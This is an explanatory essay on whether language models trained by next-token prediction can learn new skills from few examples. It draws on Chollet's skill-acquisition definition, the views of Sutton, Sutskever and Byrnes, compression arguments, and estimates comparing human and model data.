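# Can next-token prediction produce models that learn new skills from little data?

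## What does it mean to learn a skill from little data?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the passage and repeating. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Developers train them mainly by next-token prediction, adjusting a neural network until it gives high probability to whatever came next in a very large collection of text. The resulting models can translate, write software and answer exam questions. Researchers disagree about whether a model built this way can also learn a skill that was not in its training text from the handful of examples a person would need. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the word "learning" for different processes and measure them in different ways.

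### How developers train a language model

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a network uses to turn the tokens so far into probabilities for the next token. The three open models in *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, have about eight billion weights each.

Training changes the weights so as to lower one number, the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

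loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

or, in words, the average of minus log p(token given the earlier tokens). Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, and the loss is 1.80. Most of it comes from the last token, which the model thought very unlikely. If training raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss falls to 1.03. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective the other way up, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise.

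The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. The loss does not measure how much text the model has already been trained on, so a loss of 1.80 counts the same whether the model reached it after a billion tokens or a trillion.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The base models in *Structure Over Scale* were pretrained on roughly 15 trillion tokens (Apertus 8B), 15.6 trillion (Llama 3.1 8B) and 36 trillion (Qwen 3 8B). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes its common supervised form, in which developers continue next-token training on curated dialogues where an assistant answers a user well.

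Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check. When the check is automatic, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model trained this way. Its training compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases, rewarding code only if it passed every test.

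### Having a skill and being quick to acquire one

Two hypothetical learners use labelled examples to practise an invented task, sorting strange symbols into two groups by a hidden rule. An examiner tests each learner at four points.

| Examples seen | Quick learner, correct | Slow learner, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 52% |
| 100 | 90% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90% |

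Two learners can both score 90% on a final test even if one needed far fewer examples to get there. To see the difference, an examiner can change the rule and give each learner ten new examples. If both learn at the same rate as before, the one that needed fewer examples will return to 90%, while the other will be close to guessing.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It is better described by a curve than by the moment of first success, because a model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later on. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) pretrained several small models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and tracked how often each model had encountered a given fact. It then measured recall as a function of the number of encounters, instead of following the common approach of recording when a model first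 answers a question about the fact correctly.

A person's final score is a fair clue to their learning ability. A strong chess player, for example, must have learned the game within one lifetime, while also learning everything else. A machine may have acquired its skill differently. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related point about people in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best; the other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the student with 100 hours would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and compared current models to the student with 10,000. This is only an analogy, but it explains why two observers can accept the same test score and still disagree about what kind of learner produced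 it.

Whether a definition of intelligence measures skill or speed of learning also affects which systems meet it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked several published definitions against the claim that current models amount to artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under one based on skill acquisition. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, so the results illustrate the disagreement more than they settle it.

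### Chollet's definition

The best-known definition of intelligence based on speed of learning comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns what it starts with and what it meets in training into new skills. The definition's four parts are scope, generalization difficulty, priors and experience. Chollet meant it as a practical way for researchers to compare machines with each other and with people, not as the only correct definition.

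*Scope* is the range of tasks considered and a judgement of how valuable skill at each one is. Chollet held that any useful measure requires choosing a scope, and he chose tasks that matter to humans.

*Generalization difficulty* is the distance between what worked in training and what the test requires. Chollet measured it with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. His measure is the amount of code needed to turn the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples into one that passes the test, divided by the length of the shortest passing program. It ranges from 0, when the shortest training solution already passes, to 1, when that solution doesn't help at all. In Chollet's example, a learner sees that the number −0.75 is labeled False and 0.15 is labeled True. "Greater than zero" is about the shortest rule that fits, but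 it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

*Priors* are what a learner knows or assumes before it sees the task. Chollet measured them as the share of the solution that the learner starts with. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to this measure, however much of it the learner has.

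*Experience* is the total relevant and new information that the system receives over the steps of learning. If a fast learner has absorbed enough after 10 steps of a 100-step course, Chollet counted only those 10 steps. For a slow learner that needs the whole course, he counted all 100, because material it has failed to absorb still counts as new each time it appears.

In simplified form, the definition is

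intelligence ≈ average over the tasks in scope of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Suppose the two symbol-sorters have equal skill, face equal generalization difficulty and begin with priors of 0.2 on Chollet's scale. The quick one takes in 0.3 units of experience and the slow one 4.8, much of it repeated. The score is divided by priors plus experience, which is 0.5 for the quick learner and 5 for the slow one, so the quick learner scores ten times as high. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that reaches the required level only some of the time scores lower.

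The denominator reflects Chollet's main criticism of how researchers tested AI at the time. He argued that developers could reach any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough priors or data, without improving the system's ability to generalize. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on priors. Its engineers had written in its knowledge and search, and neither the program nor the method carried over to much beyond similar board games. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet imagined a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited recordings, the table could play any video game well but would still barely generalize. His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It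 could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found strategies that reliably beat it.

The argument shows that high skill alone is not enough evidence of efficient learning, but a system with a lot of data can still be an efficient learner. Chollet's harsher judgment of the neural networks of his day rests on additional premises about how they generalize.

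### How to count what a learner already knows

The standard objection is that the measure's value depends on how one counts priors, and there is no agreed way to count them.

The mathematical version comes from the logician Yuri Gurevich. The length of a shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) pointed out that this amount can be arbitrarily large and that Chollet's quantities are ratios. He took a task with a generalization difficulty of 1/100 and moved to a language in which every program is a million units longer. The ratio became 1,000,001/1,000,100, so a task that had looked trivial now looked about as hard as the scale allows. The priors term changes too. If the solution takes 100 units to write from scratch and 1 unit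 given the system's starting knowledge, the system's priors are 0.99; in the second language they are 99/1,000,100, or about 0.0001. Researchers could agree on one language, but Gurevich added that no program can calculate these shortest lengths, or even approximate them to within a fixed error.

This damages the formula more than the idea. Gurevich himself liked the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and thought the formalism was unimportant to it. Chollet conceded that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He proposed comparing only systems with similar priors, fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it. He designed the ARC puzzles for such comparisons, so they assume little beyond what developmental psychologists believe infants start with: a sense of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple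 geometry.

The practical difficulty remains for language models because their starting knowledge is so unlike an infant's. If a pretrained model masters a new task from five examples, observers will disagree about whether it needed only those five or also the 15 trillion tokens of its pretraining. Chollet's formula puts priors and experience in the same denominator, so the useful part of each lowers the score, whereas a plain count of examples leaves out priors. But nobody can easily say which part of the 15 trillion tokens was useful. Sutskever told Patel that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data.

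People bring priors to new tasks too. Patel suggested two human counterparts to pretraining: childhood and billions of years of evolution. Sutskever saw some similarity in each but also large differences, above all that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model sees in pretraining. A comparison between a model and a person therefore has to state what it counts as data for each, because counting the model's pretraining but nothing from before the test for the person decides much of the result in advance.

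### Three learners under one name

Someone who asks whether "a language model" learns quickly may have any of three things in mind.

| Learner | What changes | Data to count |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | The weights, and the change lasts | Every token or scored attempt used in training |
| Trained model reading a prompt | Only the text in front of the model; the weights stay fixed | Examples in the prompt, with all earlier training as priors |
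| Whole system | Notes, tool results and stored files, and the weights too if developers train further | Attempts, actions and feedback, plus whatever knowledge its builders put in |

Suppose a company invents a private notation for its stock records and wants a model to use it. Its engineers could fine-tune the model on annotated records, and the question would be how many records it takes to train the notation into the weights. They could instead paste three annotated records into the prompt. If the model then reads a fourth record correctly, it has shown in-context learning, which is improvement on a task from material in the prompt with the weights unchanged. A new session without those records starts from nothing. The engineers could also give the model a file for notes, a program that checks its answers, and permission to try again. This system may then handle the notation reliably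 even though the weights never changed and no single prompt held enough examples.

Chollet's framework separates the process that acquires a skill, which he called an "intelligent system", from the product that exercises it, which he called a "skill program". His example was a training algorithm for games and the frozen network it outputs. On that reading, a pretrained language model is a skill program, and the efficiency to measure is that of its training. But a frozen language model can also use examples of a task in its prompt to adjust its answers, and measuring this ability requires treating the frozen model as the learner. Both uses of the framework are legitimate. 15 trillion tokens of training data would count as experience if the learner is the training process, and as priors if it is the prompted model.

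Testing a whole system, rather than a model alone, raises the further problem of who did the learning. Such a system includes a harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes harnesses that researchers built with a few of the benchmark's unfamiliar games in mind. On a variant of one game, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation took this as a sign that the harness supplied a handcrafted strategy that suited some games and not others. If so, part of the skill came from the engineers. If a harness contained no knowledge of the games, whatever the system worked out would be its own.

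According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation during use, and less from larger models alone. A current product's result may therefore depend heavily on reinforcement learning or tools, so it cannot by itself show what next-token prediction achieves. The three learners can also differ in how much data they need. The same model might need thousands of examples to change its weights reliably, three to follow a pattern in a prompt, and a dozen attempts with a notebook to master a game.

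## Why might predicting text produce skilled models that learn slowly?

The case for expecting slow learners from next-token prediction has four steps.

1. A model lowers its loss by predicting common text well, and the loss is the same however much data that took.
2. With enough data, a large stock of special-purpose patterns can lower the loss as far as a general ability to learn would.
3. Training therefore has no need to produce the general ability.
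4. A model that lacks the general ability gains a new skill only when developers supply new data for that skill.

Different critics argue for different parts of this, and the parts need different kinds of support.

### What each step rests on

The loss doesn't measure how much data a model has used. It is an average over tokens, so common material affects it most. Suppose a model improves at a subject that makes up one token in a million, raising the right token's probability there from 0.01 to 0.9. The average loss falls by 0.0000045. If the model instead raises the probability of some common words, which make up one token in a hundred, from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss falls by 0.0018, about four hundred times as much.

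Whether stored patterns can do as well as a general ability is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the text and the network. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), describes two experiments with contrasting results. In 2022, researchers trained an early GPT variant on lists of Othello moves without showing it the board or the rules, and its internal activity came to represent the board anyway. In a more recent study, researchers trained models on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City until their predictions were nearly flawless, but the models' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. So accurate prediction can accompany either a coherent or an incoherent grasp of a subject, as the second step requires. But representing an Othello board is very different from being able to learn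 an unfamiliar game, and neither experiment, as Transformer describes them, tested how fast a model learns something new.

The third step is a modest inference from the first two. Training might well produce an ability even if good prediction doesn't require it. To show that there is no reason to expect the ability, a critic has to say something about how training selects among solutions that predict equally well.

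In a September 2025 interview (Patel, *Richard Sutton*, 2025), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, criticized gradient descent, the procedure developers use to lower the loss through small weight adjustments. He argued that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but when several solutions fit, nothing in the procedure selects one that generalizes well. As evidence, he said that training a network on something new often damages what it had already learned. He attributed good generalization, when it does occur, to researchers who adjust the set-up until it works.

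Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that there may be only one way to get all of those problems right, and that a model which finds the only solution has not generalized. He added that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. These replies make his position hard to test, because any success can be attributed to a lack of alternatives, tinkering by researchers or unknown training data. He saw good transfer nowhere in modern deep learning, so on his account a network that learned by gradient descent from games or robots, rather than text, would have the same weakness.

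The evidence for the fourth step comes from the industry's recent history. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interviews with Sutton and Sutskever, argued that models had improved mainly because developers gave them wider and better data. He found it unclear whether sample efficiency had improved much over the previous few years. His evidence included the market in specialised examples that companies buy from human experts, and the speed at which rivals catch up. The research group Epoch had reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Patel reasoned that the gap should be wider if training tricks drove progress, because a rival can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface but can't copy tricks that way.

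This last argument is suggestive at best. Training tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers, and a short gap could mean that everyone's learning methods are improving together.

Patel argued more directly against the view that pretraining is the machine's version of evolution. If pretraining only makes up for what people inherit, a pretrained model should need little data to learn the next skill. Patel thought it did not work that way, because an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred different professors, whereas developers still need large amounts of expert data to add a skill to a pretrained model. His argument concerns learning by changing a model's weights, which is different from learning from a manual in the prompt. Two years earlier, in *Francois Chollet* (2024), Patel had pressed Chollet on learning from the prompt,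 citing a Google result in which Gemini 1.5 translated a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving its grammar book and dictionary. He was partly playing devil's advocate, but the example still counts against stating the fourth step without qualification.

The fourth step also doesn't imply that such models are unprofitable. Developers pay to train a skill once and then use it in billions of sessions, so they can make money even if training is extremely wasteful, as Patel pointed out.

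### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. The weakest is that next-token prediction does not guarantee fast learning. A stronger one is that it does not produce fast learning in practice, and the strongest is that it cannot produce fast learning.

| Conclusion | What would refute it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction does not guarantee fast learning | A proof that every model with a low enough loss on varied text learns new tasks quickly | One fast-learning model, since another with the same loss might be slow |
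| Prediction does not produce fast learning in practice | Existing models, trained only by next-token prediction, that learn many new tasks from few examples | A fast system that may owe its speed to reinforcement learning or to its harness |
| Prediction cannot produce fast learning | One such model, now or later | A system that learns fast because a separate algorithm keeps updating its weights |

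A critic can establish the weakest conclusion with a single model that predicts well and learns slowly. The strongest conclusion requires an argument that covers every model anyone could train this way, which even a long list of failures can't provide. The middle conclusion applies only as of a given date, because a new model could overturn it. It also requires a standard for "fast", which in this debate is usually how fast a person learns.

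Chollet told Patel in 2024 that he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. It is hard to show that a task is new when only the developer knows what the training data contained. One way around this is to test models on unfamiliar puzzles and games, which has produced striking results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games designed to be unfamiliar, using a harness that let it carry notes forward. The score reflects the whole system, so it is weak evidence about prediction alone.

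### Where the critics place the fault

The best-known critics agree that current models lack something, but they disagree about which part is to blame. Several of them are criticising something other than next-token prediction.

Sutskever suspects that a principle of learning is missing. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called obvious. He argued that evolution might explain why people see and move so reliably, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for this explanation. If people also learn these quickly and robustly, they probably have a better general learning method and not just useful inborn knowledge.

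That supports the middle conclusion, but Sutskever didn't go as far as the strongest one. He said a machine could probably learn this way and cited people as proof, but added that human neurons might do more computing than researchers think. He thought people have a robust value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going, which lets a learner driver notice mistakes without a teacher. When Patel asked whether pretraining might supply one implicitly, he said it could, though this wasn't obvious. His everyday example of poor generalization was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Both of his explanations for this involved reinforcement learning, so the example doesn't show what prediction does by itself.

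Sutton sees a more basic problem in learning from examples of what people said. He told Patel that a text predictor has no goal in the world, so nothing counts as the right thing to say and nothing that happens afterwards can correct it. Patel suggested that imitation at least gives a model a good starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, because he thinks knowledge can only count as prior knowledge if there is a truth to check it against. Sutskever, by contrast, left open the possibility that a better use of pretraining could supply much of what is missing.

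Chollet's objection concerns what a trained model is, and his view has changed more than the others'. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his weblog in February 2024, he described language models as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, which works through "memorization and interpolation", where interpolation means filling the gaps between stored examples. He told Patel that year that a model has a bank of small solution programs. Given a familiar kind of problem, it fetches the right program and fills in the numbers. When no stored program fits, it would have to assemble a new one from parts, and Chollet thought models were very poor at this.

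In that conversation he conceded that knowledge matters to intelligence, because assembling a new program requires a memory full of parts, and that larger models do pick up more general patterns. He still would not call the result intelligence. He argued that the number of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so a model trained on millions of tasks has covered practically none of them. By August 2024 he held the strongest conclusion, or something near it. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes a conference talk in which he argued that language models could not scale to artificial general intelligence.

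Four months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzle test, on which GPT models had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Chollet's reaction, as recorded by Willison, was that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT-family model had, and that everyone needed to update their intuitions about AI. In January 2025 Chollet wrote that passing the test showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, but not how much.

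Chollet kept his earlier view of models that only predict text, though he dropped it for some larger systems built around them. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, guided by a language model, and he maintained that a language model producing a single answer still struggled with novelty. In 2026, discussing the games in ARC-AGI-3, he told Fast Company that current models were still "reliant on memorization and retrieval". The best models scored below 1% on the games that spring, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) reports him as saying that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence. He said this before scores rose in September.

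The researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most explicit claim that next-token prediction cannot produce models that learn new skills from little data, though his claim is narrower than it sounds. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) describes a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from nothing over a million steps. Engineers train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the program's moves throughout that process. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue by itself. Byrnes asks whether it could learn in the program's place.

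Byrnes granted that an ideal imitator could reproduce another system's learning by searching through every possible program until it found the learning program itself, then running it. But training a transformer searches only through settings of the transformer's weights, and it ends at whichever setting comes closest. With those weights frozen, the network would have to reproduce in its temporary activity everything that the original system achieved by changing its own weights over millions of steps. Byrnes thought this impossible in practice, even if the network could write out thousands of steps of reasoning.

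Byrnes's argument is about learning over long periods. He wrote that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. But he accepted that future models might reproduce what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, and he cited a 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues on how in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. His argument could therefore allow for models that learn a modest skill from a handful of examples. He also mentioned a possible counterexample, a 2022 paper by Laskin and colleagues on getting a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm, but hesitated to take it at face value. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted him as also believing that developers cannot turn later training stages into real continual learning, though he did not argue for this.

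Byrnes blames the frozen network, since his ideal imitator has the same task as the transformer and succeeds. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blames the network's design and what it predicts. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI, according to Transformer. In his alternative, a network predicts an abstract summary of what it will observe, rather than every word or pixel, while a second system acts and learns from the consequences. A robot using Meta's version learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun was still pursuing the idea in 2026, when his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion for it. But someone could agree that scale alone would not lead to human-level AI and still think that language models learn some things quickly.

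### A general rule may be cheaper than a million special cases

The third step assumes that a collection of special cases and a general ability are equally good ways to lower the loss. One reply is that storing them takes different amounts of the model's capacity.

The reply starts from the fact that any text predictor can serve as a compressor. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a token with probability 0.01 takes 6.6. A lower loss therefore means a smaller file. But whoever unpacks the file needs the model as well, and a rational compressor would minimise the sum of the two:

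total length = bits to describe the model + bits to encode the text using the model

Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle.

Suppose a text is full of correct sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 999. There are a million such sums, and storing each one takes about 31 bits, 20 for the pair of numbers and 11 for the answer. Suppose also that a general procedure for addition takes 2,000 bits. If the text contains only 50 different sums, storing them all takes fewer bits than the procedure, at 1,550. At 65 sums the procedure takes fewer, and at a million the stored list takes 31 million bits. The procedure also gives the right answer for sums that never appeared in the text. On this reasoning, the second step gets the effect of more data backwards, because adding varied data makes storing special cases less efficient compared with learning a general procedure.

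Limited size also pushes models to learn regularities in text. Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining text had nearly 2,000 tokens for every weight, more than a network of that size can store word for word. Unless it captures regularities, it will predict much of the text badly.

Patel put a version of this to Chollet in 2024, citing grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much longer training, finds a solution that also works on new ones. Chollet accepted that compression gives language models some ability to generalize, and he explained grokking by the same principle of finding the shortest description. But he denied that this would let a model generalize beyond the range of its training data.

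The reply refutes a careless version of the third step, which says that nothing ever favours a general solution. How much more it shows depends on several factors that the addition example leaves out. Ordinary training minimises only the loss, not the length of the model's description. The number of weights limits how much a network can store, but a network with spare capacity can keep its special cases. A network without enough capacity can also predict rare material badly instead of learning a general solution, and the earlier arithmetic shows that this raises the loss very little.

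Gradient descent may also miss a short rule when one exists. A coherent street map is a compact way to predict driving directions in New York, but the models in that experiment made nearly flawless predictions without learning one.

A tight limit on model size may not help. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern speculates that people generalize well because the brain is far larger than its data require and learns from a small, varied and heavily filtered set of experiences. On this hypothesis, an artificial network trained in a similar way, with very large weight adjustments, would perform poorly until near the end of training, memorize little and then generalize much better than existing networks. If that is right, the abundance of text is part of the problem, and making models smaller would be the wrong remedy.

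A model that learns general rules may still lack a general ability to learn. A procedure for addition compresses sums but doesn't help with an unfamiliar notation. Training favors the ability to learn only if the text contains many passages in which learning from the beginning makes the rest easier to predict. A technical manual, for example, may define its own symbols and then use them for two hundred pages. Authors can always invent new symbols, so no stored set of notations will cover them all. A model can provably lower its loss by adapting within a text in this way, but compression alone doesn't determine how far the resulting ability extends beyond the kinds of passage in the training data. Even if it extends far, it would let the trained model learn quickly from its prompt without necessarily making the training process any faster.

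## How much more data do language models use than people?

By adulthood, a person has heard and read roughly 200 million words, while developers train leading language models on at least ten trillion tokens. Almost everyone agrees that this gap is enormous, but they disagree about what else people learn from and how much of the gap would remain in a fairer comparison.

### The counts

Patel assumed that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years of 16-hour days at that rate come to 210 million words, which he rounded to 200 million tokens. For children, the usual figure is 100 million words by age 12 or 13, which comes from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child gets. That figure is probably too high. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a 2017 study by Gilkerson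 and colleagues found that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. Extending that rate to age 12 gives tens of millions of words.

Toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, according to the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Frank added that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would be "a nonsense generator" if trained on 30 million words.

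Patel put the training data of frontier models at somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion and Qwen 3's 36 trillion are at the low end of that range, as is the 40 trillion published for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing tokens by words gives these ratios:

| Training text | Toddler (30 million words) | Age 12 (100 million) | Adult (200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
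| 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| 40 trillion tokens | 1.3 million | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 200 trillion tokens | 6.7 million | 2 million | 1 million |

Patel called the difference "close to a million fold". For an adult, a gap that large would require a model trained on nearly 200 trillion tokens, which is within his range but five times the largest published figure cited here. The LessWrong post instead understates the gap for a 12-year-old, putting it at roughly four orders of magnitude, or 10,000, although its own figures for training data give 150,000 to 400,000. All the ratios are slightly too high because many words take more than one token. They also leave out reinforcement learning, in which, as Patel noted, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

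These ratios don't measure sample efficiency, because the model and the person don't end up with the same abilities. Gwern doubted that anyone alive could come near a language model across the whole range of questions that researchers use to test models, though he thought experts still usually won in their own fields. Some of the trillions of tokens went toward that breadth. Frank's example is closer to a fair test because it holds the data fixed and compares the results, but it doesn't show how many words GPT-2 would need to match a toddler.

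### Evolution and the senses

Defenders of the models often reply that evolution served as people's pretraining. Patel answered that the genome is too small to hold it. He put the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome actually needs only about 750 megabytes, since it has about 3 billion base pairs and each takes two bits. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's guess for the current frontier, needs about 10 terabytes at two bytes a weight, which is about 13,000 times as much.

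So evolution can't have given people anything like a set of pretrained weights. It could still have given them a very good way to learn, since a learning algorithm may be short. Patel thought it more likely that evolution found the right settings and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime. This concedes part of the objection, because people would then owe their efficiency to inheritance. But that inheritance would be compact enough that developers might one day copy it, and it is hard to see how it counts in favor of current training methods. Copying it may be difficult, according to the LessWrong post, because selection took hundreds of millions of years to shape drives such as curiosity, and recreating the more intricate ones could require a lot of computation.

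A second reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a child's eyes send the brain about 1,150 terabytes by age four, or 57 times the 20 terabytes in ten trillion tokens of text. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. The LessWrong post lowers the rate to 10 bits a second per fiber, based on measurements of guinea pig retinas, allows for the overlap between the two eyes, and compares the result with 40 trillion tokens. It still estimates that by age 12 the eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text contains.

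Patel himself estimated that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood, about a thousandth of what he thought frontier models train on. He gave no derivation, but the two estimates are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. The larger one counts the signal leaving the eye. Gwern considers that number meaningless because most of the signal is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a computer screen. He says attempts to measure the information in an image, a video or a sound usually come to the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

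Blind and deaf people provide a test of whether the amount of data people take in explains their intelligence. Byrnes, commenting on the post, said vision makes up more than 99% of the data going to the brain, though he hadn't double-checked the figure. He observed that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else except where sight itself matters, whereas they should be at a huge disadvantage if the amount of data explained human intelligence. Patel made the same argument and added that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Gwern made a more qualified version of the argument, saying that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tasks but that their ability to reason about new problems often remains normal.

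This is strong evidence against counting bits, but weaker evidence against the idea that experience beyond text matters, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people who respond. The LessWrong post argues that a child learns most of what a word means through such experience and adds the label later, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from the words that appear around it. Gwern considered whether having a body and being free to explore might explain the gap, but was unconvinced because training on robot data had not improved models at other tasks, and because children left to choose will watch the same video hundreds of times.

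### What people bring to a new task

Driving is the standard example of fast human learning. According to Patel, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He claimed that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with moving objects.

Whether the claim holds depends on which miles one counts. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's driverless cars have driven 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion using its supervised system. A 16-year-old who is awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 3,600 times that long, and Waymo's is about 70 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting those would bring its total closer to Patel's range. Tesla may not have trained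 on every mile its customers drove.

The LessWrong post attributes much of the difficulty to the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at low precision, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment that holds the data fixed, in which a general learning algorithm spends 18 years' worth of time exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argued that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because if one could, somebody would already have taken that much easier route. The post's author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years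 of varied driving.

An experiment on video games gives better evidence of how much prior knowledge helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed how things looked without changing the layout, rules or shortest solution. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than once or was told the goal.

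| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above with textures, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

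With everything masked, people took about eleven times as long and explored almost at random. This figure may understate the difficulty, because many players gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing. To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, they trained a reinforcement-learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its type of network is built to treat things that look alike as similar.

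The experiment shows that much of what looks like quick learning, though not necessarily all of it, is knowledge people already had. In the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Replacing the pictures therefore cut the ratio of agent to human actions from about 1,300 to about 600. Nobody can test people who have no prior knowledge, and some of the remaining gap may reflect knowledge that the new pictures didn't hide, such as how gravity works, what arrow keys do and that games have goals.

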